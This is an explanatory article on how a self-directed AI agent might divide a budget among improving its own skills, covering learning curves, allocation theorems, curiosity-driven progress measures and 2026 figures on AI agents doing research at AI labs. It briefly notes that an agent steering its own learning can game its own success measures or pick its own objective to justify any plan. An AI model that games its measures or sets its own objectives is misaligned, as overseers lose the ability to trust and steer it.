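# How a self-directed AI agent should allocate effort across improving its own capabilities

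## What a self-directed agent can improve, and with what budget

A self-directed AI agent is an AI system that decides, at least in part, which of its own capabilities to improve next. It may train the neural network at its core, write itself new tools, or edit its own program. Each of these uses limited computing time, money, or attention from the people who supervise it, so dividing the agent's effort is a resource allocation problem. Relevant research includes curriculum learning (the study of how to order training tasks), work on curiosity in robots, and the mathematics of repeated choice under uncertainty. The newest work concerns agents that run on large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

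Suppose one such agent has sole use of a computing cluster for a week. In tests, it completes 70% of coding tasks, solves 40% of mathematics problems and correctly answers 20% of questions that require web research. Its users mostly ask for coding, but it has little room left to improve there. Mathematics answers are easy to check, so practice is easy to run. Nobody knows whether a week of practice would improve its web research. The agent has to pick one skill or split the week among them.

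### What the agent can change

Its options depend on which parts of itself it can alter. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into the model, meaning the network itself, and the scaffold: the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. (Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, call roughly the same surroundings the harness.)

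Changing the model means training it, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The agent can imitate worked examples, or it can attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. Ren and colleagues describe training as slower but more stable, with gains that spread across many tasks. It is also more expensive, because it needs computing time and either expert demonstrations or an environment where the agent can practise and have its attempts judged. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, point out that such environments tend to be narrow, so training in them usually produces specialists. Training on mathematics may also improve or worsen the agent's coding, an effect researchers call transfer, so the agent must set aside some budget to retest skills it did not practise.

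Changing prompts and memory takes far fewer resources. The prompt holds the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of a task, and memory holds facts and records of earlier attempts. An agent can quickly add a line to its web-research instructions telling itself to check the date of every page, and can delete it just as quickly. Each added line uses a little compute every time the model processes it and takes up some of the limited space in the model's input.

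A library of skills or tools falls somewhere in between. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each new skill it learns and stores the program for reuse. Getting a program to work may take many attempts. Reusing it then takes almost no effort, but it only helps with tasks where it applies.

The agent can also rewrite its own control code, which governs how it plans, when it abandons an approach and what it retrieves from memory. Making an edit takes very few resources, but testing whether it helped takes more, because control code affects everything the agent does and a bad edit can stop the agent from working at all. Several research systems already edit their own code, sometimes including the part that proposes the edits.

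The agent with a week to spend has to choose both which skill to work on and which part of itself to change. Two days of training on web research might achieve no more than an afternoon of writing a better search tool. Ren and colleagues say scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than training. That is a reason to try them first when the agent is unsure, and to save training for gains worth keeping across many tasks. This is only a rule of thumb, because there will be skills that no prompt or tool can supply.

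### Competence, learning curves and budget

A *skill* (or capability) is a group of related tasks on which performance can be measured and improved. *Competence* is the agent's measured performance on a skill, usually its success rate. A skill's *learning curve* is competence as a function of the effort spent on that skill, and *learning progress* is the change in competence over a period of practice. The *allocator* is the part of the system that decides how much effort each skill receives. A *curriculum* is the order and proportions in which training tasks appear.

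The *budget* is whatever limited resource the improvement consumes. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a group of agents that spent a combined 800 hours on one research problem and used about $18,000 of computing. That is about $22.50 an hour, so running one agent for a week at the same rate would cost about $3,800. Training a large model can cost far more. Human attention can run out before the money does. Anthropic also reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its agents produced more code.

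Computing time nearly always has another use, too. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that, in the training workloads the company analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. People made that switch, but an agent faces the same tradeoff. When it spends a day on mathematics, it gives up whatever it would have gained by spending that day on something else.

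Suppose the agent has the following three learning curves. The example uses invented numbers and assumes, for simplicity, that practicing one skill does not affect the other two.

| Skill | Start | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| Web research | 20% | 22% | 26% | 34% |

How the agent should divide a seven-day budget depends on how much each skill counts. If it spends three days on coding, three on mathematics and one on web research, its average competence ends at 52.3%. If it swaps the coding and web-research shares, the average ends at 55.3%, so the second plan is better when all skills count equally. But if 80% of users' requests concern coding and 10% concern each of the other skills, the agent completes more requests under the first plan, 68.9% against 67.7%.

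The agent does not have this table on Monday morning. After one day on each skill, it would have seen gains of 3, 10 and 2 points, and web research would look like the least promising choice. Yet the third day of web research is worth 8 points, more than the third day of anything else, and the agent can discover this only by continuing to practice a skill that looks unpromising. Mathematicians study this kind of problem as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by pulling its arm. In the textbook version, playing a machine does not change its payouts, but practice does change a skill, so the closer model is an *improving bandit*, whose arms pay more the more often the gambler pulls them. Theorists usually assume diminishing returns, which fits the coding and mathematics rows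 of the table. A skill that improves slowly at first, like web research, is harder to handle.

### Degrees of self-direction

Agents vary widely in how much of this they decide for themselves. In a conventional training run, people fix both the list of skills and the share of effort each one gets. An agent with somewhat more freedom sets the shares, but people still fix the list. If the list is coding, mathematics and web research, the agent can move effort from one to another when the gains stop, but it can't add a skill.

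An agent with an open list can add skills that nobody named. It might notice that scanned tables keep causing its web research to fail, and start practising on them. Voyager has an open list, and so to some extent does SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that practises on tasks a language model proposes. An agent with the most freedom can change the objective, the standard by which it scores its plans. It might decide that equal competence across skills matters more than what its users request. In the invented week above, that decision would reverse the choice of plan even if every learning curve stayed the same.

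Liu and van der Schaar use a different division, based on metacognition, the psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking. They define metacognitive learning as a process on two levels. On the lower level, the agent attempts tasks and learns from them. The upper level steers this learning. It plans what to learn and how, based on knowledge of the agent's abilities, the tasks and the available ways to learn, then evaluates the results to revise the plan. Liu and van der Schaar call the process extrinsic if people fixed these steering functions in advance, and intrinsic if the agent performs them itself. Since people wrote every agent's starting program, the distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

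Their case studies show that an agent can control one of these functions and not another. STaR, a 2022 method for teaching language models to reason, is largely extrinsic. The model attempts problems with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. When it needs help, it gets the answer as a hint and produces reasoning to match. It never assesses its own abilities or changes the procedure. Voyager keeps track of what it can do and uses that to pick its next task, but its method for acquiring skills never changes. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small virtual town, comes closest to revising aims. The characters reflect on what has happened to them, develop new interests and plan around those, though they are not trying to get better at solving problems.

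EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb but had very little ability to judge the changes. Ren and colleagues recount that, in practice, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune the unproductive rules.

Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed, human-designed loops will not sustain improvement for long. A loop that suits one domain may fail in another. For example, training on verified answers works for arithmetic but does little for fine motor skills. A loop can also stop working as the agent improves. If an agent grades its own work, and its ability to produce solutions outgrows its ability to check them, the grades stop being a useful guide and improvement stalls.

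Both problems are real, but evidence that intrinsic control solves them is limited so far. The best evidence is that Voyager outperformed a version with an expert-designed curriculum, but that result comes from a single game. The three systems differ in purpose and in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of who controls the learning. Liu and van der Schaar accept that their hypothesis still needs systematic study. They favour sharing the steering functions between agents and people, partly because an agent that directs its own learning can pick up unsafe behaviour or learn to game its own measures of success.

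### Where systems stood in late 2026

The fullest figures on AI systems improving AI systems come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and concern the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete, without human intervention, the research tasks staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks (inference code runs a model after training).

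The rise over time probably overstates how much the agents improved. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and as The Rundown AI notes, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. That choice is an allocation decision, and the researchers were making it rather than the agents.

Anthropic's best-known figure concerns code. As of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A broader index followed in September, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, sorted them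 into categories and had Claude rate how automated each one was. By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous. To lead a task, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains, means to complete most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. (Outside checks on such figures exist but are limited: Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

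These measures show how well agents carry out research that somebody else has chosen. They aren't evidence that the systems already decide what to improve. OpenAI's September post sorts AI research into six phases, the first of which, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, though share of text is a crude measure, since a decision that redirects a month of work may fit in one sentence. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) reports the largest growth in research and infrastructure code, followed by technical help and review. According to OpenAI's post, people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

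Anthropic's $18,000 project shows how far agents can get on a research problem that people have chosen. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored success as the share of that gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

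There is some evidence that judgement is improving as well. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked its models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 others, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. All of these decisions were also made within investigations that a person had already begun, so they were much smaller than deciding how to use the next week of training.

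## The best division of effort when learning curves are known

If the agent knew every learning curve in advance, it could calculate how to spend its week. No real agent has this knowledge, but the known-curve case gives the best score any allocator could reach. It also separates facts about how fast skills improve from choices about what the improvement is worth, and these choices matter at least as much as the curves.

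Write the budget as $B$ and the effort spent on skill $i$ as $x_i$. That effort brings the skill to level $f_i(x_i)$, where $f_i$ is its learning curve. An aggregation function $A$ combines the levels of all $n$ skills into one score. The allocation problem is

$$\max\; A(f_1(x_1), \ldots, f_n(x_n)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + \cdots + x_n = B, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

### Equal marginal gains

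We first consider a score that is a weighted sum, $w_1 f_1(x_1) + \cdots + w_n f_n(x_n)$. The weight $w_i$ might be the share of users' requests that call for skill $i$. We also assume that every curve is concave, meaning each further unit of practice adds less than the one before.

Now move a small amount of effort from coding to mathematics. The score loses the weighted slope of the coding curve, times the amount moved, and gains the weighted slope of the mathematics curve, times the same amount. If mathematics has the larger weighted slope, the move raises the score, so the original plan was not the best one. At the best plan no such move can help. The weighted marginal gain must therefore be the same for every skill the agent practises:

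$$w_i f_i'(x_i) = \lambda \quad \text{whenever } x_i > 0.$$

A skill gets no practice if the first unit would yield no more than $\lambda$, the value of one extra unit of budget. Rao (2026) proves in *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* that when the learning curves are smooth and strictly concave, exactly one plan is best, and it has this form.

The agent can find the plan with a simple search. It guesses a value of $\lambda$, finds the effort at which each skill's weighted slope falls to that value, and adds up the efforts. It then raises $\lambda$ if the total exceeds the budget or lowers it if the total falls short, and repeats until they match. Engineers call this procedure water-filling. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses it, with curves that level off exponentially, to divide a language-model agent's budget among the phases of a single task.

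Equalizing marginal gains can divide effort differently from an equal split or a split in proportion to the weights. *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (2018), which concerns human attention, compares these policies for the curve $1 - e^{-0.1x}$ and budgets of 5, 20 and 100. If two skills with weights 0.8 and 0.2 follow that curve, equalizing marginal gains gives the first 13.9 more units of effort than the second when the budget allows. With a budget of 5, the second gets nothing. With a budget of 20 the split is about 17 to 3, and with 100 it is about 57 to 43. An agent that copied its users' 80:20 mix would do well at a budget of 20, but at 100 it would put 80 units into the first skill, long after there was almost nothing left to gain from it.

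### How the objective sets the breadth

In a weighted sum, each skill contributes to the score independently. Rao drops that assumption. He starts from a saying attributed to the martial artist Bruce Lee, that someone who has practised one kick ten thousand times is more to be feared than someone who has practised ten thousand kicks once. Whether this is good advice depends on what wins fights. If a fighter needs only one excellent kick, practising a second is a waste.

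To cover the range between these cases, Rao gives all skills the same learning curve $f$ and scores a plan by

$$U_p = \left( f(x_1)^p + \cdots + f(x_n)^p \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the total of all skill levels. As $p$ grows, high levels count for more, and in the limit only the best skill counts. The table compares several ways of splitting 100 units of effort equally, for an agent with twenty skills to choose from and the learning curve $f(x) = 1 - e^{-0.1x}$ for each.

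| Skills practised | Effort on each | Level of each | Total skill ($p = 1$) | Score at $p = 2$ | Best skill (very large $p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.92 | 3.67 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.71 | 5.71 | 2.02 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.39 | 7.87 | 1.76 | 0.39 |

Every row has the same learning curve, but the best plan covers twenty skills in one column, eight in the next and one in the last.

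Rao's main result explains where the eight comes from. Because the outer root does not affect which plan comes first, it is enough to maximise the sum of $f(x_i)^p$. Define the efficiency of a practice level as

$$r(x) = \frac{f(x)^p}{x},$$

the contribution to the score per unit of effort. A skill that receives $x_i$ units contributes $x_i \, r(x_i)$. No skill can have an efficiency above the maximum of $r$, so no plan can score more than $B$ times that maximum. A plan reaches this ceiling only if every skill it includes sits exactly at the most efficient level, $x^*$. The best plan is then to practise $B/x^*$ skills to that depth and leave the rest alone.

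To find $x^*$, take the logarithm of the efficiency, $p \log f(x) - \log x$, and set its derivative to zero. This gives

$$\frac{x^* f'(x^*)}{f(x^*)} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The left-hand side is the elasticity of the learning curve, the percentage gain in skill from 1% more practice. At $p = 2$ the condition is an elasticity of one half, so 1% more practice raises the skill by 0.5% and its square by about 1%, which just matches the increase in effort. It is better to practise fewer skills more deeply when the elasticity is above $1/p$, and to add skills when it is below.

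For the curve in the table, the elasticity is $0.1x/(e^{0.1x} - 1)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as $x$ increases and passes one half at $x = 12.56$. Dividing 100 by 12.56 gives 7.96, so the best equal split is eight skills at 12.5 units each, and each reaches a level of about 0.71. At $p = 1$ the elasticity would have to equal 1, but it is below 1 once practice has begun, so the agent should spread its effort over the whole list. At $p = 10$ the best equal split is three skills, each at a level of 0.96. One skill is better than two only when $p$ is above about 103, because two skills with 50 units each both reach 0.99.

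The most efficient depth does not depend on the budget. If the agent in the example had 200 units instead of 100, it should practise sixteen skills to the same level of about 0.71 rather than push the original eight further. It should go deeper only once every skill on the list has reached that level.

Rao's theorem does not prove that the eight-skill plan is the best possible plan, because it requires $B/x^*$ to be a whole number and here it is 7.96. When $B/x^*$ is fractional, no plan reaches the ceiling. Comparing the whole numbers on either side gives the best equal split for this curve, but an unequal split might do better. The gap hardly matters in this example, since eight skills come within 0.001% of the ceiling on the sum of squares. It matters more for small budgets. With 19 units, the best equal split is two skills, which falls 2.8% short of the ceiling.

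Rao also assumes that every skill starts from zero. At $p = 1$ a head start adds a constant to the score, but at higher $p$ it changes how much practice adds. With $p = 2$, raising coding from 70% to 72% adds more than three times as much to the sum of squares as raising web research from 20% to 22%. An objective with $p$ above 1 therefore also favours skills the agent is already good at.

A larger budget can call for fewer skills. Grofman and Owen (1987), in *A Theorem on the Optimal Allocation of Effort*, study a student who must correctly answer a majority of exam questions, one from each section of a course. The chance of a correct answer rises in proportion to the time spent on a section, and one unit of time guarantees it. With three sections, the student should study all three if there are up to 1.125 units of time, and only two if there is more. With thirteen sections, the student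 should study all of them when time is below 6.16 units and only seven, a bare majority, when it is above 6.30. A poorly prepared student needs luck to pass, and studying every section allows more combinations of correct answers that would be enough. A student close to mastering seven sections does better to make sure of those seven. Rao's agent adds skills as its budget grows, while this student drops them, mainly because the two are scored differently.

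### Skills that differ in difficulty

So far every skill has had the same learning curve. Now suppose two skills have curves of the same shape, but one takes four times as long to learn. The easy skill follows $f(x) = 1 - e^{-x/5}$ and the hard one follows $1 - e^{-x/20}$. The score is the sum of the two levels, weighted equally.

The best split depends on the budget, so neither "work on your weaknesses" nor "take the easy wins" is right for every budget. The easy skill's curve starts four times as steep, so that skill gets the first 6.9 units of effort. By then its slope has fallen to the hard skill's starting slope. The hard skill then gets four fifths of each further unit, because its slope falls more slowly. With a budget of 10, the easy skill gets 7.5 units and the hard one 2.5. With a budget of 50, the easy skill gets 15.5 and the hard one 34.5.

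Partial skill may be worth nothing, as when the agent must pass a certification test before anyone will let it do a certain kind of work. Skill $i$ is then worth $w_i$ once the agent has invested $\tau_i$ units of effort, and zero before that. Rao shows that dividing effort among such skills is the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

Taking the skill with the highest value per day first does not always give the highest total. Suppose an agent has seven days and three possible tests: one worth 9 points that takes five days of preparation, one worth 6 that takes four, and one worth 5 that takes three. The five-day test is worth the most per day, but choosing it leaves only two days, too few to prepare for either of the others, so the agent scores 9. The other two tests fill the week exactly and bring 11. This is a knapsack problem,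 which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. A computer can try every combination of a dozen skills, so the difficulty matters mainly for agents with long lists. If all the skills are worth the same, the problem is easy, because the agent does best by mastering the quickest ones first.

### Slow starts and prerequisites

Many skills fall between a smooth concave curve and an all-or-nothing test. Their learning curves are S-shaped, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The web-research row in the earlier table looks like the bottom half of such a curve.

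For such curves, equal marginal gains no longer guarantee the best division. Suppose there are twenty identical skills with the curve $f(x) = x^2/(x^2 + 100)$, 100 units of effort and a score that adds up the levels. Giving 5 units to each skill makes all the marginal gains equal but leaves every skill low on its curve, for a total of 4.0. Giving 10 units to each of ten skills and nothing to the others raises the total to 5.0. Rao's efficiency argument still works here, because it requires only that the curve be continuous and start at zero. The most efficient depth is where the average gain per unit, $f(x)/x$, is highest, which here is 10 units. Because 100 units bring exactly ten skills to that depth, no plan scores higher than the ten-skill plan.

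In the related case of $p = 2$, squaring the curve $1 - e^{-0.1x}$ produces an S-shape, because the square of a small number is very small. An objective that rewards excellence therefore affects the best plan in much the same way as a slow start to learning, and both favour focusing on a limited set of skills.

The general problem is hard when the S-shaped curves differ from one another. *DELMU* (2018), a paper on dividing capacity in mobile networks, repeats a proof by Udell and Boyd that maximising a sum of S-shaped functions under arbitrary linear constraints is NP-hard. An agent with a single budget has simpler constraints than that proof assumes, but a very steep S-curve is almost all-or-nothing, so there's still little reason to expect a quick method that always works.

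A greedy allocator, which always chooses the largest next gain, can miss a better plan even with only three skills. In the invented week with its 80:10:10 mix of requests, choosing greedily each day gives the earlier plan of three days of coding, three of mathematics and one of web research, which completes 68.9% of requests. Moving two days from mathematics to web research would raise that to 69.2%. The greedy allocator misses this plan because web research improves so slowly at first.

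Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, found a similar divide in how a person should split study time. With concave curves, the items the learner knows least well should get the most time. If all items share one curve, this follows from equalizing marginal gains, since the curve is steeper lower down. With logistic curves, a common type of S-curve, they found that the best division changes with the available time "in complex and surprising ways".

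The best plan can change abruptly as the available study time grows. Suppose two items follow the logistic curve $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where one unit of study adds 1 to $z$. The learner starts at 27% on the first item ($z = -1$) and 2% on the second ($z = -4$). With four units of time, the best plan spends all four on the first item and brings it to 95%. With six units, the best plan spends 1.5 on the first and 4.5 on the second, and both end at 62%. The switch comes at five units, above which the learner should spend most of the time on the weaker item instead of none.

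With concave curves and a weighted sum, a larger budget never takes effort away from any skill, so an agent whose budget might change can begin with a small plan and extend it later. With S-shaped curves, the agent needs to know its budget early, because otherwise it may find that it has already put too much effort into the wrong skill.

Prerequisites also create slow starts. If an agent cannot do useful web research until it can read scanned tables, and nobody asks it to read tables for their own sake, then practice on tables has no immediate value, and an agent that looks only at the next gain will never choose it. One remedy is to treat the two skills as a package, whose combined learning curve stays flat while the agent learns to read tables and rises afterwards. This is easy when the prerequisites form a single chain. When one skill supports many others, or when skills help and hinder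 each other to varying degrees, the score can no longer be split into one term per skill, and Rao notes that the efficiency argument can then fail altogether.

### The strategic student

Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer introduced the allocation problem to research on self-directed learning machines in 2012. Their "strategic student" has limited time to study several topics and wants the highest average mark. The student must choose what to study and, in some versions, which learning method to use. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) describe the solution as always studying the topic whose learning curve is currently steepest. They add that the student tends to start with simple topics and move to complex ones, and skips some topics entirely if time is very short.

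Nobody has to program in this progression from easy to hard, because it follows from the curves. In the two-skill example, the easy skill received the first 6.9 units of effort because its curve was steeper, and the hard skill received most of the effort after that.

If the exam date is fixed and the topics are independent, though, the final mark depends only on the total hours spent on each topic, not on the order of study. Working from easy to hard helps when the exam might come early, because with concave curves, a student who always studies the topic with the steepest slope has the best possible average at every moment. Prerequisites are another reason to study in a definite order. Lopes and Montesano give the example of a robot that can collect geological samples more easily once it has made a map of the area.

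The easy-to-hard rule stops being optimal when a hard topic starts slowly and then yields a large gain, as web research does in the invented week. It can also fail when the easy topics carry little weight, because the best division depends on the weighted slopes. For the rule to work, "easy" has to mean that the student improves quickly *now*. This excludes topics the student has already mastered, which may feel easy but have flat curves.

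The greedy rule loses nothing when the curves are independent and concave and effort is allocated in small steps. For a broader class of problems with diminishing returns, in which the agent builds up a set of practice examples that may overlap, Lopes and Montesano cite a classic theorem that greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They warn that without diminishing returns, greedy selection can do far worse, in some problems worse than choosing at random.

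### Unknown curves and the choice of objective

All of these plans require learning curves that the agent does not have. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, stress that the best division of study time is very sensitive to the shape of the expected curve, which learners cannot see in advance. Theory does not settle the shape either. According to *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022), psychologists have described the diminishing returns of practice with both exponential curves and power laws. In that paper's model, learning follows an exponential curve if progress slows only because the learner is approaching the difficulty of the task, and a power law if progress also slows with time.

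If the learning curve in Rao's problem is a simple power law, $f(x) = x^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, elasticity is the same at every level of practice, so no depth is most efficient. The best plan switches abruptly from practising every skill to practising only one when $p$ rises above $1/\alpha$. At $p = 2$, a learner with $\alpha = 0.4$ should practise every skill, while one with $\alpha = 0.6$ should practise only one.

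Suppose the true curve is the exponential one from the table, and the agent has measured it only between 5 and 12.5 units of practice. A power law with an exponent of 0.65 fits that range to within two percentage points. With $p = 2$, an agent using this fit would put all 100 units into one skill and score 1.00 instead of 2.02. This particular error would be easy to catch, because the fit predicts a success rate of about 275% at 100 units.

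A subtler error in the curve can change the best plan a lot but lower the score only slightly. The curve $0.14x/(1 + 0.14x)$ stays within five points of the exponential over the first ten units, a difference that a test of 100 tasks could easily miss. Under this curve, the best plan is to practise fourteen skills instead of eight. If the agent practises fourteen when the exponential is correct, it scores 1.91, only about 5% below the best. The agent should therefore worry less about the exact rate at which gains diminish than about more basic mistakes, such as giving up on a skill that improves slowly at first or extending a curve far beyond the data. It also needn't commit to a whole curve at the start, since it can estimate its current progress from data and adjust as it goes.

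The agent can learn the shape of a learning curve from practice, but not the weights or $p$, because these describe what people want from it. If requests arrive one at a time and each draws on a single skill, a weighted sum is a reasonable choice, and the agent can make a first estimate of the weights from a log of requests. That estimate needs correcting, since users soon stop asking for things that the agent does badly. A high $p$ makes sense when one excellent skill can stand in for the others, for example when the agent belongs to a team and colleagues cover everything else.

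Some jobs need the opposite of a high $p$. If a report takes web research, mathematics and code, and fails when any of them fails, its chance of success is roughly the product of the three success rates. At the starting levels of 20% for web research, 40% for mathematics and 70% for coding, that is 5.6%. Ten more points of coding would raise it to 6.4%, while ten more points of web research would raise it to 8.4%. Rao's family of objectives, with $p$ at 1 or above, does not include this case, so choosing $p$ from that range would be a mistake for such jobs.

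The people who rely on the agent or answer for its work should make these choices before they see its plan. An agent free to set $p$ could justify almost any plan. With the curve in the table, for example, one value of $p$ favours twenty skills and another favours one. The agent can help by estimating the curves and reporting how the best plan changes with $p$, which would show people when their choice matters. Even a small design decision can matter. Grofman and Owen observe that if the examiner draws questions at random from the whole course, instead of taking one from each section, a student who has mastered 80% of the material is no longer certain to pass. Concentrating on a bare majority of sections then gains the student nothing.

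## Measuring competence and learning progress

If skills are independent and returns diminish, the agent only needs to know which skill will have the largest weighted gain from the next unit of effort. It has to estimate that gain from past results.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress as a future gain. If $P_t(g)$ is the agent's chance of succeeding at task $g$ after $t$ practice attempts, its learning progress over the next $k$ attempts is

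$$P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g).$$

To measure how much it would gain from practising each task, the agent would have to practise them all before choosing one. Most methods therefore use the most recent gain instead, $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$, where $P_t(g)$ is the agent's performance on task $g$ at time $t$.

The last gain is a good estimate of the next one as long as the rate of learning changes slowly. In the invented week, coding gains 3, 2 and then 1 point a day, so yesterday's gain is slightly higher than today's. Web research gains 2, 4 and then 8 points, so yesterday's gain is only half of today's. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) illustrates the resulting behaviour with a learner that ignores an activity it has already mastered and another that is too hard to learn. It practises the remaining two in turn, starting with the one it learns faster.

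Even a perfect forecast of progress on each task can lead to the wrong choice of what to practise. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions that together ensure such a forecast leads to the right choice: all tasks count equally, practising one task doesn't affect performance on another, and practice now doesn't change how much later practice will help. The first is unnecessary if the gains are weighted by each task's importance. The third fails if one skill is a prerequisite for another. But it is stricter than necessary, because when practice has diminishing returns, it reduces later gains without making it wrong to choose the task with the largest immediate gain.

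### Rewarding progress instead of error

The idea of following progress came from research on curious machines. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions, and he wanted them to choose informative actions. He first proposed rewarding the agent whenever a prediction was wrong. As the agent learned, its errors and its reward would both shrink, and it would get "bored" and move on.

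Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that rewarding an agent for its errors fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose an agent can watch either a coin toss, which it will always guess wrong half the time, or a machine with a hidden rule, where practice cuts its error rate from 40% to 10%. An agent rewarded for errors always gets more reward from the coin, so it never leaves it. An agent rewarded for *reducing* its errors gets a total reward of 30 percentage points from the machine and nothing from the coin.

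Schmidhuber added a second module that learns how reliable the agent's predictions are in each situation, and rewarded the agent for changes in that estimate. He tested it in a simulated world with 100 states, where the world's reactions to the agent were partly random and partly predictable. The agent's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, which wasted time on states with nothing to learn.

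A robot can fall into the same trap without true randomness. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that is rewarded for prediction errors and discovers that it can run fast into a wall. The laws of mechanics determine how it bounces, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict the bounce. Without that knowledge, it could keep crashing into the wall for the reward indefinitely. An activity can be unlearnable because its causes are hidden from the learner or because it is too complex for the learner's methods.

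Rewarding a fall in errors also causes a problem if the robot pools the errors from all its activities. Suppose it makes many errors when gripping objects and few when tracking a moving light. Each time it switches from gripping to tracking, its recent error rate drops, and it is rewarded for progress without having learned anything. Oudeyer and colleagues avoid this by dividing the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and keeping a separate record of errors for each. When a region fills up, the system splits it in two.

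They tried this on a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat. The robot could reach a toy elephant to bite and a hanging toy to bash, and a second robot imitated its sounds. Oudeyer recounts that in every run the robot began with disorganised movements and advanced in stages to more complex activities, in an order nobody had programmed. It discovered what it could do with the objects, and that it could interact vocally with the other robot.

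### Four ways to estimate progress

The simplest estimator of learning progress is the success rate over a recent batch of attempts minus the rate over an earlier batch. Oudeyer and colleagues smooth the error rate over about 25 predictions and compare it with its value 15 predictions earlier. They criticise Schmidhuber's measure because it compares the learner just before and just after a single experience, so chance can affect the result.

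A second method fits a straight line to the whole series of successes and failures and uses its slope to measure learning progress. If competence rises steadily, this method reaches the same precision as a comparison of the first and second halves with about a quarter fewer attempts. Comparing only the first and last thirds achieves more than half of that reduction.

Both methods need little extra computation because they reuse practice attempts as measurements, but they give no new information about a skill the agent has stopped practising. The agent may have become worse at that skill through disuse, or better by practising something similar. Periodic evaluation solves this by testing the agent on every skill at regular intervals, but it can take more attempts than the practice itself. When Gaven and colleagues needed accurate reference values, they ran 2,048 test attempts on each group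 of tasks after every 1,000 practice attempts, so the tests for one group alone outnumbered the practice attempts two to one. They did not test each of 25,000 tasks separately because that would have taken too much computation.

The fourth method trains a model to predict success from a description of the task. The model can pool evidence from similar tasks to estimate success on tasks the agent has never tried. *MAGELLAN* is an example.

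All four methods usually record how well the agent performs on its first attempt at a task. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress after the agent has had time to adapt to the task. For instance, an agent might always fail its first search on an unfamiliar website but learn to succeed by the third try instead of the tenth. First-attempt scores would miss that improvement. The paper leaves testing this idea to future work.

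### How many tests a small gain requires

A success rate measured on a limited number of tasks is partly luck, and the difference between two such rates contains the luck of both. If the true rate is $p$ and the agent attempts $n$ tasks at each of two times, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

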